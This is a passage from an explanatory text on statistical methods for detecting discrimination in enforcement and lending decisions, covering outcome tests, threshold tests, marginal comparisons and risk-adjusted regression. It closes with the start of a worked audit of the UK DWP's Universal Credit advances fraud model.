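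Comparing selection rates as well doesn't always help. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, constructed two imaginary cases with the same observable results. In both, officers search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 percent of the red searches and 44 percent of the blue ones. Both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers. That is correct in the first case, where the thresholds are 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue. In the second, they are 30 percent for red and 25 percent for blue, so the officers are stricter with blue drivers. The different thresholds produce the same results because the spread of risk also differs. Guilty blue drivers are easier to tell from innocent ones in the second case.

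Simoiu and colleagues considered the second case quite ordinary. If members of a group expect police to single them out, for instance, the innocent may act as nervously as the guilty, which makes the two harder to tell apart. When Gaebler and Goel applied the plain outcome test to police stops in California, it indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large agencies, a result they doubted. Methods that estimate the thresholds themselves can reduce the problem, but they require further assumptions.

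### The dispute over mortgage defaults

Infra-marginality was central to a dispute among housing economists in the 1990s. In *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996) followed Becker's advice and examined loan outcomes. They counted defaults up to early 1993 on nearly 220,000 mortgages made between 1987 and 1989 and insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Among the 1987 loans, 9.0 percent of Black borrowers had defaulted, compared with 4.3 percent of white borrowers. Adjusting for the characteristics of borrowers, loans and neighbourhoods left a gap of about 2 percentage points. If lenders had held Black applicants to a higher standard, Becker's argument would predict fewer defaults among them, so the result seemed to count against widespread bias.

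Berkovec and colleagues made adjustments because they knew that average default rates can mislead. They reasoned that a lender sees things about an applicant that aren't in the researcher's data. If the lender sets a higher bar for Black applicants, then Black borrowers must be better in those unrecorded respects than white borrowers with the same recorded characteristics, and should therefore default less often.

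Critics attacked both the simple and the adjusted comparison. Against the simple one, *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination* (Galster, 1996) gives an example in which white applicants need a creditworthiness score of 20 for an FHA loan and minority applicants need 25. Minority applicants also need a higher score for an ordinary mortgage, which pushes some of the more creditworthy ones into the FHA group. These higher requirements raise the average score of minority FHA borrowers from 32 to 45. The white average is 47, so minority borrowers still look like the worse risk, and the test misses the discrimination. *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination* (Quigley, 1996) concludes that a higher Black default rate is compatible with lenders having held Black applicants to a higher, equal or lower standard.

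The adjusted comparison has another defect, which Tootell, one of the economists behind the Boston study, described in 1993. It can miss discrimination even when the researcher has everything the lender saw. If lenders accept white applicants who score above 60 but Black applicants only above 65, Black and white borrowers who both score 70 will still default equally often, so the adjusted gap is zero. The discrimination affects applicants who score between 60 and 65, and that range has no Black borrowers to compare with white ones.

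So the adjusted test can only work if the researcher is missing something the lender knew. But important missing facts may also differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to the lender's standard. *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination* (Brueckner 1996) shows algebraically how this affects the test. If the lender holds Black applicants to a higher standard, those it approves will be better in unrecorded respects, which lowers their default rate. If Black applicants have weaker credit histories on average and the data omit credit history, this raises the default rate of those approved, so the net effect can be in either direction. The FHA data did lack credit histories, and Berkovec and colleagues estimated that this had inflated the effect of being Black on default by up to 40 percent, which was not enough to reverse it.

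Brueckner thought the critics were right, but added that Berkovec and colleagues had acknowledged most of these points themselves. R Street's *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact* is less careful. It applies Becker's argument to FHA loans from 2013 to 2017 and treats equal or higher default rates as showing that there is no problem. But when groups have different risk distributions, a higher default rate can't rule out discrimination by a lender, just as a low hit rate can't prove discrimination by a police force.

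### Vehicle searches in Maryland

In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) tried to defend the outcome test with a theory of how drivers respond to police. Their data came from detailed records that Maryland agreed to keep when it settled a lawsuit. The American Civil Liberties Union had filed the suit in 1993, accusing the Maryland State Police of using a racial profile. The records covered nearly 1,600 searches on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999, but not the drivers whom officers stopped without searching. Black drivers accounted for 63 percent of the searches and, by an earlier count, about 18 percent of the motorists on the road.

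Officers found drugs on 34 percent of the Black drivers they searched and 32 percent of the white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11 percent, based on 97 searches. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the figures for Black and white drivers were consistent with officers simply trying to find as many drugs as possible, while those for Hispanic drivers suggested prejudice.

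That conclusion depends on a model in which the average and the marginal hit rate are the same. A driver who carries drugs gains u if no officer searches the car and loses j if one does. Carrying is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of a search is below

u / (u + j)

The break-even chance is 10 percent for a driver with u = 1 and j = 9, and 20 percent for one with u = 1 and j = 4. Officers think a search is worthwhile if the chance of finding drugs is above some threshold t.

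Suppose drivers of some type, say young men in rented cars, carry drugs more often than t. Officers would search all of them, and carrying would no longer be worth the risk. If these drivers carried less often than t, officers would not search them, and carrying would be worth the risk again. The only stable outcome is that drivers of every type carry with probability exactly t, and officers search each type just often enough to keep it there. No type is above the threshold, so infra-marginality disappears and each type's hit rate equals t, which means that equal hit rates imply equal thresholds.

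Even if the model is correct, equal hit rates don't establish equal treatment. In the example, officers search one type of driver 10 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, although both are equally likely to have drugs in the car. If the types differ only in race, an innocent driver of one race is twice as likely to be searched as an innocent driver of the other. Knowles and colleagues called this statistical discrimination and accepted that people may consider it unfair.

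### Evidence against the equilibrium

If officers and drivers adjusted to each other in this way, and searches were equally burdensome for officers everywhere, hit rates would be the same on every road, but they weren't. The settlement covered all searches by the state police, and only about a third of those were on Interstate 95. *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga 2009) analysed the rest as well. Between 1995 and 2006, searches of white drivers found drugs 28 percent of the time on Interstate 95 and 41 percent of the time elsewhere. Prejudice between races can't explain a gap among white drivers. Sanga suggested that officers may search too much on a road with a reputation for trafficking, or may value finds there more because they tend to be larger.

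The wider data also changed the result for race. Across Maryland in the original period, the hit rates were 35 percent for white drivers, 29 percent for Black drivers and 10 percent for Hispanic drivers. Using the original model, Sanga interpreted these rates as evidence of bias against both minorities. The police may have behaved better on Interstate 95 because the lawsuit was about that road. But location explained some of the gap between Black and white drivers, which shrank by about a fifth when searches were compared within the same locations.

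Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, found a weakness in the theory. The model assumes that officers can search any type of driver as often as they like, but they can't if they never see most of the cars. If officers see only a tenth of all drivers, the chance of a search is at most 10 percent, even if they search every driver of a given type whom they see. A driver with a break-even chance of 20 percent will therefore carry drugs on every trip, and every search of such a driver will succeed. These drivers are far above the threshold, so the problem of infra-marginality returns. If more of them are Black than white, unprejudiced officers would have a higher hit rate for Black drivers, and the equal rates in Maryland could conceal prejudice. Dharmapala and Ross showed that the figures for Black men were compatible with prejudice against them, no prejudice,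 or prejudice in their favour.

Persico and Todd defend the model in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, which extends it to officers with different prejudices and drivers with different motives, and finds no sign of racial bias in searches in Wichita, Kansas. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, found that Texas highway troopers who search more drivers do not have lower hit rates. This gives some support to one of the model's implications, since it is what one would expect if the extra drivers they search are about as risky as the others. An auditor would need similar evidence from the agency in question before treating its average hit rate as its threshold.

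The theory looks least plausible for an agency like Marta's. Many overpayments are honest mistakes, and the chance of a check doesn't change how often people make them. Claimants also rarely know what raises their score. And the software flags every claim above the cut-off, whereas the theory assumes it flags a random share of each type. Nothing here moves everyone's risk towards the threshold, so an auditor should expect infra-marginality.

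### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The examples so far have used accurate hit rates, but in practice the agency under suspicion usually decides what counts as a hit. The table adds three kinds of faulty measurement to the earlier example, in which a department found violations in 50 percent of its checks on group A and 33 percent on group B. The last column shows the results if the department uses a threshold of 0.30 for both groups, which have the same risk distribution.

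| What the auditor compares | Thresholds of 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B | Threshold of 0.30 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | A 50%, B 33% | A 50%, B 50% |
| Violations recorded by staff who are harsher on B | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 62.5% |
| Violations found when staff search B more deeply | A 30%, B 30% | A 30%, B 45% |
| Money recovered per check | A $1,000, B $1,000 | A $1,000, B $1,500 |

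Each fault hides the double standard against B in the middle column. In the last column, each fault makes the department look biased against A, although there is no double standard.

In the second row, staff wrongly record a violation in a quarter of the group B cases where there was none. Marta's unanswered letter may have led to one such entry. If the files separate unanswered letters from established violations, an auditor can recount. Staff can also distort the figures by letting members of A off with an unrecorded warning. This lowers A's hit rate, so A appears to be treated unfairly when staff are in fact favouring it.

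The same conflict of interest arises in mortgage lending. Yinger argues in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination* that the default studies actually counted foreclosures, and the lender decides when to foreclose. When borrowers fall behind, a lender might offer a white borrower a new payment schedule but foreclose on a Black borrower. That would raise the recorded default rate for Black borrowers and make it look as though they had gotten their loans too easily. Yinger had only anecdotal evidence that lenders did this, but the default figures alone couldn't rule it out.

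In the third row, investigators search group B cases more thoroughly. They find 90 percent of the violations in the group B cases they check and 60 percent in the group A cases, perhaps because they ask B for twelve months of bank statements and A for three. A recorded hit rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of violations that investigators find, so a more thorough search can offset the drop in hit rate caused by a lower threshold. An auditor can look for this if the files record what each check involved. The Maryland records, for example, included whether officers had used dogs.

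In the last row, the agency judges its checks by the money they bring in. The average violation is worth $2,000 in group A and $3,000 in group B, and the larger sums make up for B's lower hit rate. But the same measure can make the agency appear to check poor claimants too readily. If their allowances are half the size of another group's, the same hit rate brings in half the money.

Money is sometimes a reasonable measure. Becker's test was about profit, and Yinger pointed out that a lender cares about the size of a loss as well as the chance of one. Knowles and colleagues noticed that the few Hispanic drivers caught with drugs tended to have very large amounts, though there were too few of them to be sure. If officers were after quantity, the 11 percent hit rate for Hispanic drivers might reflect that aim instead of prejudice. A tax office that looks for large sums may likewise have a lawful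 reason to check some groups' returns on weaker suspicion. Honest taxpayers in those groups still face more checks, and an auditor who reports only the money found per check would miss this.

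## Tests that look for different thresholds

Selection rates and hit rates depend on both a group's risk distribution and the threshold applied to it. Researchers have tried to separate the two by combining the rates, modelling the risk distributions, picking out borderline cases, and estimating each person's risk.

### The robust outcome test

The robust outcome test requires only four numbers: the selection rate and the hit rate of each group. It indicates a double standard against a group if the agency selects that group's members more often but confirms violations among them less often. If one group has both the higher selection rate and the higher hit rate, the result is inconclusive.

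Suppose Marta's department investigates 600 of the 30,000 claims from group A and 400 of the 10,000 from group B. It confirms 270 violations in A and 140 in B. The selection rates are 2 percent for A and 4 percent for B, and the hit rates are 45 and 35 percent, so the test indicates a double standard against B.

Gaebler and Goel proved a theorem about when this conclusion is correct. They wrote it for lending, where selection is a benefit. In its enforcement form, if

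Pr(D = 1 | G = B) > Pr(D = 1 | G = A) > 0

and

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B) < Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A)

then t_B < t_A, provided that the risk distributions have the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let f_A(r) and f_B(r) be the densities of the two groups at risk level r. The property requires the ratio f_B(r) / f_A(r) to move in only one direction as r increases. In words, as one goes up the scale of risk, members of B must become steadily more common relative to members of A, or steadily less common, with no reversal.

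To see why this is enough, suppose B's threshold were equal to A's or higher. If B becomes more common relative to A as risk rises, the people above any given threshold are riskier on average in B than in A, so B couldn't have the lower hit rate. If B becomes relatively less common as risk rises, a smaller share of B lies above any given threshold, so B couldn't have the higher selection rate. So if B has both a lower hit rate and a higher selection rate, its threshold must be lower than A's.

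The property fails when one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's. In the next example, an agency checks everyone whose true risk is above 25 percent, regardless of group.

| True risk | Group A | Group B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 people | 20 people | 0.20 |
| 30% | 100 people | 210 people | 2.10 |
| 5% | 800 people | 770 people | 0.96 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 23% | |
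| Hit rate | 55% | 34% | |

The ratio in the last column rises from 0.96 to 2.10 and then drops to 0.20. The agency checks B more often and finds fewer violations per check, so the test wrongly indicates a double standard. The same error occurred in the imaginary case of red and blue drivers because the blue drivers' risks were more spread out.

Gaebler and Goel expect the property to hold roughly wherever high-risk and low-risk people are equally hard to tell apart in each group. They checked it with estimated risks for online loan applicants, defendants awaiting trial, pedestrians stopped by police, and law school applicants. In all four, the ratio either rose or fell, with minor reversals.

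To find out whether those reversals matter, they ran simulations with the same four sets of risk distributions, applying both the robust test and the plain outcome test to every combination of thresholds for Black and white people. When the robust test reported a double standard, it nearly always identified the right group, and when the thresholds were equal it was almost always inconclusive. The plain test often reported a double standard where there was none, or identified the wrong group.

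### Why large gaps in base rates hide a double standard

A group's base rate is the share of all its members who have committed a violation. When two groups' base rates are far apart, the riskier group tends to have both the higher selection rate and the higher hit rate, even if the agency treats it unfairly.

| True risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 people | 200 people |
| 40% | 90 people | 200 people |
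| 25% | 100 people | 100 people |
| 5% | 800 people | 500 people |

Suppose the threshold is 30 percent for A and 20 percent for B. The agency checks 100 people in A and finds 44 violations, a hit rate of 44 percent. It checks 500 people in B and finds 265, a hit rate of 53 percent. The test is inconclusive even though B faces the lower threshold, because B has the higher hit rate. B's hit rate would fall below A's only if the agency also checked the other 500 members of B, whose risk is 5 percent. The test would also miss the double standard if the thresholds were reversed, because A would have the lower hit rate but also the lower selection rate.

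In the simulations, the law school data had the widest gaps in base rates and gave the most inconclusive results. So an inconclusive result doesn't clear an agency, especially when one group is much riskier than the other.

### California police searches

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California agencies made in 2022, to see whether officers searched stopped people from some groups on weaker evidence. The test indicated a double standard against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and it was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The plain outcome test had pointed to a double standard against white people in about a third of the agencies.

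The researchers could not check the monotone likelihood ratio property in these data, because officers record many details only when they carry out a search. They relied on the fact that it had roughly held for the stopped pedestrians. The number of agencies is less reassuring than it seems, because one group's risks could be more widely spread than another's at agencies across the state, which would mislead the test in the same way each time.

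Like the outcome test, this test also requires accurate outcome data. If investigators in Marta's department recorded 48 unanswered letters from group B as violations, B's hit rate would rise to 47 percent and the test would become inconclusive.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the thresholds themselves. For each traffic stop it needs the driver's race, the police department, whether the officer searched, and whether the search found contraband. It fits these data to a simple model of what officers do:

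1. An officer in department d stops a driver of race r and judges that the chance of contraband is p. Nobody records p, which makes it a latent variable. The model treats it as a random draw from a curve for that race and department, with an average φ and a number λ that is larger when the risks are less spread out.
2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the threshold for that race in that department.
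3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is then the share of the curve above t, and the hit rate is the average of p above t. The difficulty is that each race in each department has three unknowns (φ, λ and t) but only two observed rates. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. Simoiu and colleagues closed the gap by assuming that each curve combines one effect for race and one for department:

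φ_rd = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d)

λ_rd = exp(λ_r + λ_d)

Here logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. Under the assumption, if white drivers carry contraband more often in one town than in another, the log odds for every other group differ between the two towns by the same amount. This cuts the number of unknowns to 606. The model also needs priors, which are starting assumptions about which values are plausible, and it uses data from other departments to help estimate the values for small ones.

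The test used 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Officers had nearly the same hit rate for Black and white drivers, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers was half the threshold for white drivers. The hit rate for Asian drivers was low, which on its own would suggest a double standard, but their estimated threshold was close to that for white drivers.

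In Raleigh, the threshold test reversed the result of an outcome test. Officers there searched 4 percent of the Black drivers they stopped and 2 percent of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16 and 13 percent of those searches, respectively. Under an outcome test, these hit rates would suggest that officers searched white drivers on weaker evidence. The threshold test instead put the search thresholds at a 6 percent chance of finding contraband for Black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers, because it estimated that more of the Black drivers had a very high risk of carrying contraband. Simoiu and colleagues had some independent support for that estimate. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers, and such searches succeed 52 percent of the time.

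They also ran the test with day of the week and season in place of race, and found little difference, as they should have. The gap between racial groups persisted when they analysed each year, time of day, age group and sex separately. When they counted only searches that legally require strong evidence, the threshold rose from 15 to 40 percent for white drivers but only from 7 to 8 percent for Black drivers. The order of the thresholds is therefore more reliable than their exact values.

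### What the data cannot fix

Jung and colleagues, who include two of the test's inventors, object that its results depend partly on the priors and the form of the model. The North Carolina model reproduced the observed search rates with a typical error of only 0.1 percentage points, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a different combination of curves and thresholds might fit as well. If Black drivers' risks in one city depart from the pattern the model assumes, the model can wrongly estimate a different threshold for them. Jung and colleagues also note that running the test properly takes considerable statistical knowledge.

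A comparison of only two groups is especially weak. With ten benefits offices and two groups, there are 40 observed rates, a selection rate and a hit rate for each group at each office. The model has 42 unknowns, and adding offices doesn't close the gap, so the remaining information has to come from the priors.

Central software could make the test easier to defend. If an auditor can assume that each group faces the same threshold in every office, the test has to estimate only two thresholds instead of 20, and the number of unknowns falls to 24. Besides a shared cut-off on the score, this assumption also requires that the score overstate group B's risk by the same amount in every office and that caseworkers in different offices dismiss flags in the same way.

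### Strict and lenient deciders

The hit rate among borderline cases shows where the threshold lies, without the need to model the rest of the risk distribution. One way to find borderline cases is to compare decision-makers who receive similar cases but differ in strictness. The cases that only the strict ones select are near the threshold.

Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned flagged claims from each group.

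| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient caseworker | 100 sent on, 50 violations | 100 sent on, 60 violations |
| Strict caseworker | 200 sent on, 80 violations | 200 sent on, 80 violations |
| Difference | 100 sent on, 30 violations (30%) | 100 sent on, 20 violations (20%) |

The marginal hit rate is the difference in violations divided by the difference in cases selected. It is 30 percent for A and 20 percent for B, which suggests that B faces the lower threshold. The overall hit rates, 43 percent for A and 47 percent for B, would suggest the opposite.

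The subtraction assumes that both caseworkers see the same mix of claims and rank them in the same order, so that the strict one selects every claim the lenient one would, plus others. If the strict caseworker is worse at spotting violations, the difference reflects skill as well as strictness.

Economists first used this approach to study bail judges, to whom courts assign defendants more or less at random. It is harder to apply to policing. *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches* (Shea, 2023) reports that the method's implications didn't hold in traffic data from Florida and Texas. The likely reason is that officers stop different kinds of drivers or differ in their ability to judge them.

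Anwar and Fang proposed a less demanding comparison in 2006. They grouped officers by race and checked whether the ranking of the groups' search rates changes with the driver's race. Suppose white officers search 5 percent of white drivers and 10 percent of Black drivers, while Black officers search 4 and 12 percent. White officers are then stricter than Black officers with white drivers but more lenient with Black drivers, so at least one group of officers must be using a double standard. Shea points out that the test can't identify which group of officers it is, or which drivers they disfavour. It also misses a bias that all officers share.

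### Texas highway searches

Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, analysed about 5 million speeding stops by Texas highway troopers between 2009 and 2015. They argued that chance largely determines which trooper stops a driver speeding on a given stretch of road at a given time of the week. Troopers at the 10th percentile searched almost none of the drivers they stopped, while those at the 90th percentile searched 3 percent.

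Feigenberg and Miller found that troopers who search more drivers do not have lower hit rates, which means that the average and marginal hit rates were about the same. The pattern held when they compared different stops of the same driver, and stops on either side of a boundary between patrol areas.

Extra searches of Black and white drivers were about equally successful, and extra searches of Hispanic drivers were less successful. If troopers ranked drivers in the same order, this would imply a double standard against Hispanic drivers but not against Black drivers. Yet troopers searched 2.2 percent of the Black drivers they stopped and 0.8 percent of the white drivers. Among drivers with no arrest record by the end of the study, they searched Black drivers about three times as often as white drivers.

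Feigenberg and Miller explain this by proposing that troopers can pick out a broad class of suspicious drivers but can't tell who within it is more likely to have contraband. A trooper can then search many or few of these drivers and find contraband at the same rate, so marginal hit rates can be equal however unequal the search rates are. Feigenberg and Miller calculated that troopers could search every group at the same rate and find more contraband without doing more searches in total. When they applied Anwar and Fang's comparison to the same data, they found no relative bias among Black, white and Hispanic troopers, although all three groups of troopers searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers.

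### Bail decisions in New York

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) instead used the assignment of judges to estimate each group's average risk. No judge releases everyone, but the most lenient come close enough to support an estimate of how often defendants of each race would break the terms of release if all were released. With those averages, they could compare how judges treated Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates in New York City to the judges' decisions rather than differences in defendants' risk.

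Grossman and colleagues object that this measure can show a disparity even when judges apply the same threshold to everyone. In their example, a judge releases every defendant with a 10 percent risk of misconduct and detains every defendant with a 40 percent risk. Each group has 100 defendants, with 30 at high risk in group 1 and 40 in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, of those who would behave | 63 of 81 (78%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |
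| Released, of those who would not | 7 of 19 (37%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

The measure is a weighted average of the two gaps. It is about 0.1, to the disadvantage of group 2. The judge could reduce it only by detaining some low-risk people or releasing some high-risk ones.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Arnold and colleagues set out to measure disparate impact from any source, including harm from treating people according to the average risk of others like them. Their two-thirds figure is not an estimate of how far thresholds differ, although another model in the same study did find evidence of racial bias. In an earlier version, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated that judges also had less precise signals of risk for Black defendants. A difference in precision can violate the monotone likelihood ratio property, so the robust outcome test may be less reliable in this setting.

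### When one model serves the whole agency

In Marta's department, one model scores all 40,000 claims and the same cut-off applies to each, so there are no strict and lenient deciders to compare at the flagging stage. Caseworkers still differ in strictness, and if the department assigns flagged claims to them at random, an auditor can test their decisions. To test the software, the auditor needs another source of borderline cases.

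Auditors can use an AI system's risk scores to estimate the threshold applied to each group. Suppose the system flags claims that score 0.30 or higher, and its scores are accurate for group A but overstate the risk for group B. If investigators checked every claim scoring between 0.30 and 0.32, they would find violations in just over 30 percent of group A's claims and just over 20 percent of group B's. Those rates directly estimate the level of risk at which each group's claims are flagged. Auditors of police searches can't do this, because officers don't record how suspicious they found each driver. But if caseworkers dismiss some of the borderline flags before anyone investigates, the rates will also reflect the caseworkers' choices.

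A change in the cut-off also lets the auditor isolate borderline claims. If new staff allow the department to lower it from 0.30 to 0.27, the newly flagged claims are the borderline ones, and the auditor can subtract the old results from the new, as with the two caseworkers. The model and the mix of claims have to stay the same across both periods.

Shea's own test was designed for a single decision-maker and needs neither random assignment nor a comparison with colleagues. It relies on something that changes the risk of the people an officer stops without changing the officer's standard, such as the time of day. As the mix of drivers shifts, the officer's search and hit rates for each race show how search decisions respond to risk. The test then checks whether any single standard could have produced the results for both white and minority drivers. Shea applied it to the 50 officers in Nashville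 with the most searches, who on average had made more than 2,100 stops and 250 searches of each group. Six failed at the 5 percent level, but chance alone could account for two or three failures in a single run.

A similar test might work for software, using monthly changes in the mix of renewals instead of the time of day. A fixed version of a model applies the same formula every month, while an officer may not judge cases consistently. But a new mix of claimants can change how well the score tracks true risk, which would shift the thresholds even if the formula stayed the same.

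An auditor can also use differences between human deciders to evaluate software. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull adapted their bail methods to an algorithm's recommendations. They showed that the auditor needs to know, for each group, the average outcome if everyone were released and how closely the algorithm's recommendations track outcomes. An agency whose caseworkers see only flagged claims can't supply these figures, because nobody learns the outcomes of the other claims.

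### Risk-adjusted regression

Equal marginal hit rates in Texas did not show whether troopers treated equally risky drivers alike. Jung and colleagues' method, risk-adjusted regression, tests this directly. It needs detailed records of individual cases, including each person's group, the information the decision-maker had, the decision, and the outcome of any check.

The auditor first uses the checked cases to build a statistical model that predicts violations from everything in the file. This model then gives every case in the pool an estimated risk, R̂, whether or not the agency checked it. Finally, the auditor compares selection between the groups while adjusting only for that estimate:

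Pr(D = 1 | G, R̂) = logit⁻¹( θ_G + g(R̂) )

The function g describes how selection rises with risk, and θ_G is the group effect, set to zero for group A. If θ_B is above zero, the agency selects members of group B more often than members of A with the same estimated risk. As in the earlier regression, e^θ is the odds ratio. If the software uses a sharp cut-off, narrow risk bands represent g better than a smooth curve does.

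Adjusting for risk alone avoids included-variable bias, since a postcode or a job title counts only as far as it predicts violations. The risk model should usually include group membership too, because the same file can indicate different levels of risk in different groups. An auditor's model that omits group membership could repeat the error in the score of Marta's department. Grossman and colleagues caution that including it may hide cases in which officials used race to guess at risk, so the analysis is worth running both with and without it.

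### Stops in New York and California

In the New York study mentioned earlier, Jung and colleagues applied the method to police decisions to frisk pedestrians. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for both minorities as for white people, and a regression that adjusted for everything on the stop form reduced this ratio to 1.2. To estimate risk, Jung and colleagues trained a model on frisks from 2008 and 2009 and applied it to 1.2 million stops from the following two years. Even the riskiest pedestrians had only about a 10 percent chance of carrying a weapon, and the white people officers stopped had a higher average risk than the minorities.

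They tested the method on artificial data based on these stops. In the data, race played no direct part in the decision to frisk, but officers relied on factors that were poorly related to risk and more common among minorities. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The full regression found almost no difference, while risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figures.

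Grossman and colleagues used the method on 1.5 million stops in California from 2022. They excluded searches that officers must make, such as those under a warrant. Officers searched 20 percent of the Black people they stopped, 15 percent of the Hispanic people and 9 percent of the white people. In most of the ten largest agencies, officers were also more likely to search Black and Hispanic people than white people of similar estimated risk. For most of these agencies, Grossman and colleagues could design a simple scoring rule that would find at least as much contraband with fewer searches and smaller disparities.

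The California data have a serious gap, however. Officers usually note evidence of a crime only when they search, so Grossman and colleagues had to assume there was no such evidence in the other stops. They checked how much this assumption mattered, but Gaebler and Goel consider the gap a reason to use the robust outcome test for these data instead. The robust test avoids estimating anyone's risk but requires an assumption about risk distributions that the same data can't confirm. Both methods point to stricter treatment of minorities in many agencies, and their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

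### Unrecorded evidence

A risk model can be wrong when deciders act on information that is missing from the file. Suppose caseworkers telephone claimants and investigate only those whose answers are inconsistent, but never record the calls. Of the claims they investigate, 40 percent contain violations. Of the claims they let pass that look identical on paper, only 10 percent do. A model trained on the investigated claims assigns a 40 percent risk to both. If the caseworkers let a larger share of group A's claims pass, the model overstates A's risk more than other groups', and the caseworkers look lenient towards A when they are not.

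Jung and colleagues handle this by assuming a single unrecorded yes-or-no factor, such as a suspicious answer. The auditor chooses how common it is, how much it raises the odds of selection, and how much it raises the odds of a violation. The method recalculates the group effect for each combination of these values. If the effect stays above zero for every plausible combination, unrecorded evidence of that kind can't account for all of it.

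A newer version, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, replaces the three choices with one number, ε, the largest average gap the auditor will allow between true and estimated risk:

(1/n) Σ |Rᵢ − R̂ᵢ| ≤ ε

Setting ε to 0.02, for example, allows the estimates to be off by two percentage points on average. The method then finds the largest and smallest group effects possible within that limit. It rules out risks that contradict the data, since the average true risk of each group's selected cases must match its hit rate.

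Software removes much of the problem of unrecorded evidence at the flagging stage, because it can act only on its inputs and the agency can store those. But it makes unflagged cases harder to study. An officer may treat two drivers who look the same on paper differently, so an auditor can learn something about the drivers who were let go from similar drivers who were searched. A model with a fixed cut-off flags every claim above it and none below. In Marta's department, members of group A with a true risk between 0.20 and 0.30 are never flagged, so the auditor has no outcomes for the people who should be compared with Marta and has to extrapolate their risk from riskier claims. Random checks would supply the missing outcomes.

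### Data, assumptions and failures compared

If only published totals are available, an auditor can run only the robust outcome test. The other methods give more detail but require fuller records or stronger assumptions.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust outcome test | Each group's selection rate and hit rate | As risk rises, one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other | Inconclusive when base rates are far apart; wrong when one group's risks are much more spread out |
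| Threshold test | Selection and hit rates by group for many offices, preferably with three or more groups | Risk distributions follow the chosen curves, with the same office effect for every group | Mistakes an unusual risk distribution for a different threshold |
| Tests at the margin | Outcomes by decider with random assignment, or outcomes for scores near the cut-off | Strict and lenient deciders see the same mix of cases and rank them alike | Confuses skill with strictness; comparing groups of officers misses a bias they share |
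| Risk-adjusted regression | Individual files with group, decision and outcome | The file contains everything that affects both selection and risk | Unrecorded evidence distorts the estimates; no outcomes below a fixed cut-off |

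## A worked case: the British model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age with a low income or no job. New claimants who can't pay their bills before the first payment arrives can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, which they later repay. An AI model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent. DWP has published enough figures by group for an outsider to apply the robust outcome test.

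DWP used to check claimants' circumstances face to face before it paid an advance. The National Audit Office (NAO) found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first 18 months after people could apply online (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP added several controls, and has used the model since May 2022, according to the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

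DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests. The classifier uses the details of a new claim to estimate the probability of fraud in real time. If the model classes a request as high risk, an employee reviews the available information and approves or refuses the advance. The pool is therefore every request the model scores, and selection means referral to an employee. Unlike in Marta's department, no caseworker dismisses flags before the check, so the hit rate reflects only the model's selections.

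### Referrals and refusals by group

In July 2025 DWP released a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025. It gives two ratios for each group. One compares the group's referral rate (its selection rate) with that of a comparison group. The other compares the two groups' rates of "correct" referral (their hit rates), meaning the share of referred requests that staff then refused.

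| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Correct-referral rate | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Inconclusive |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Inconclusive |
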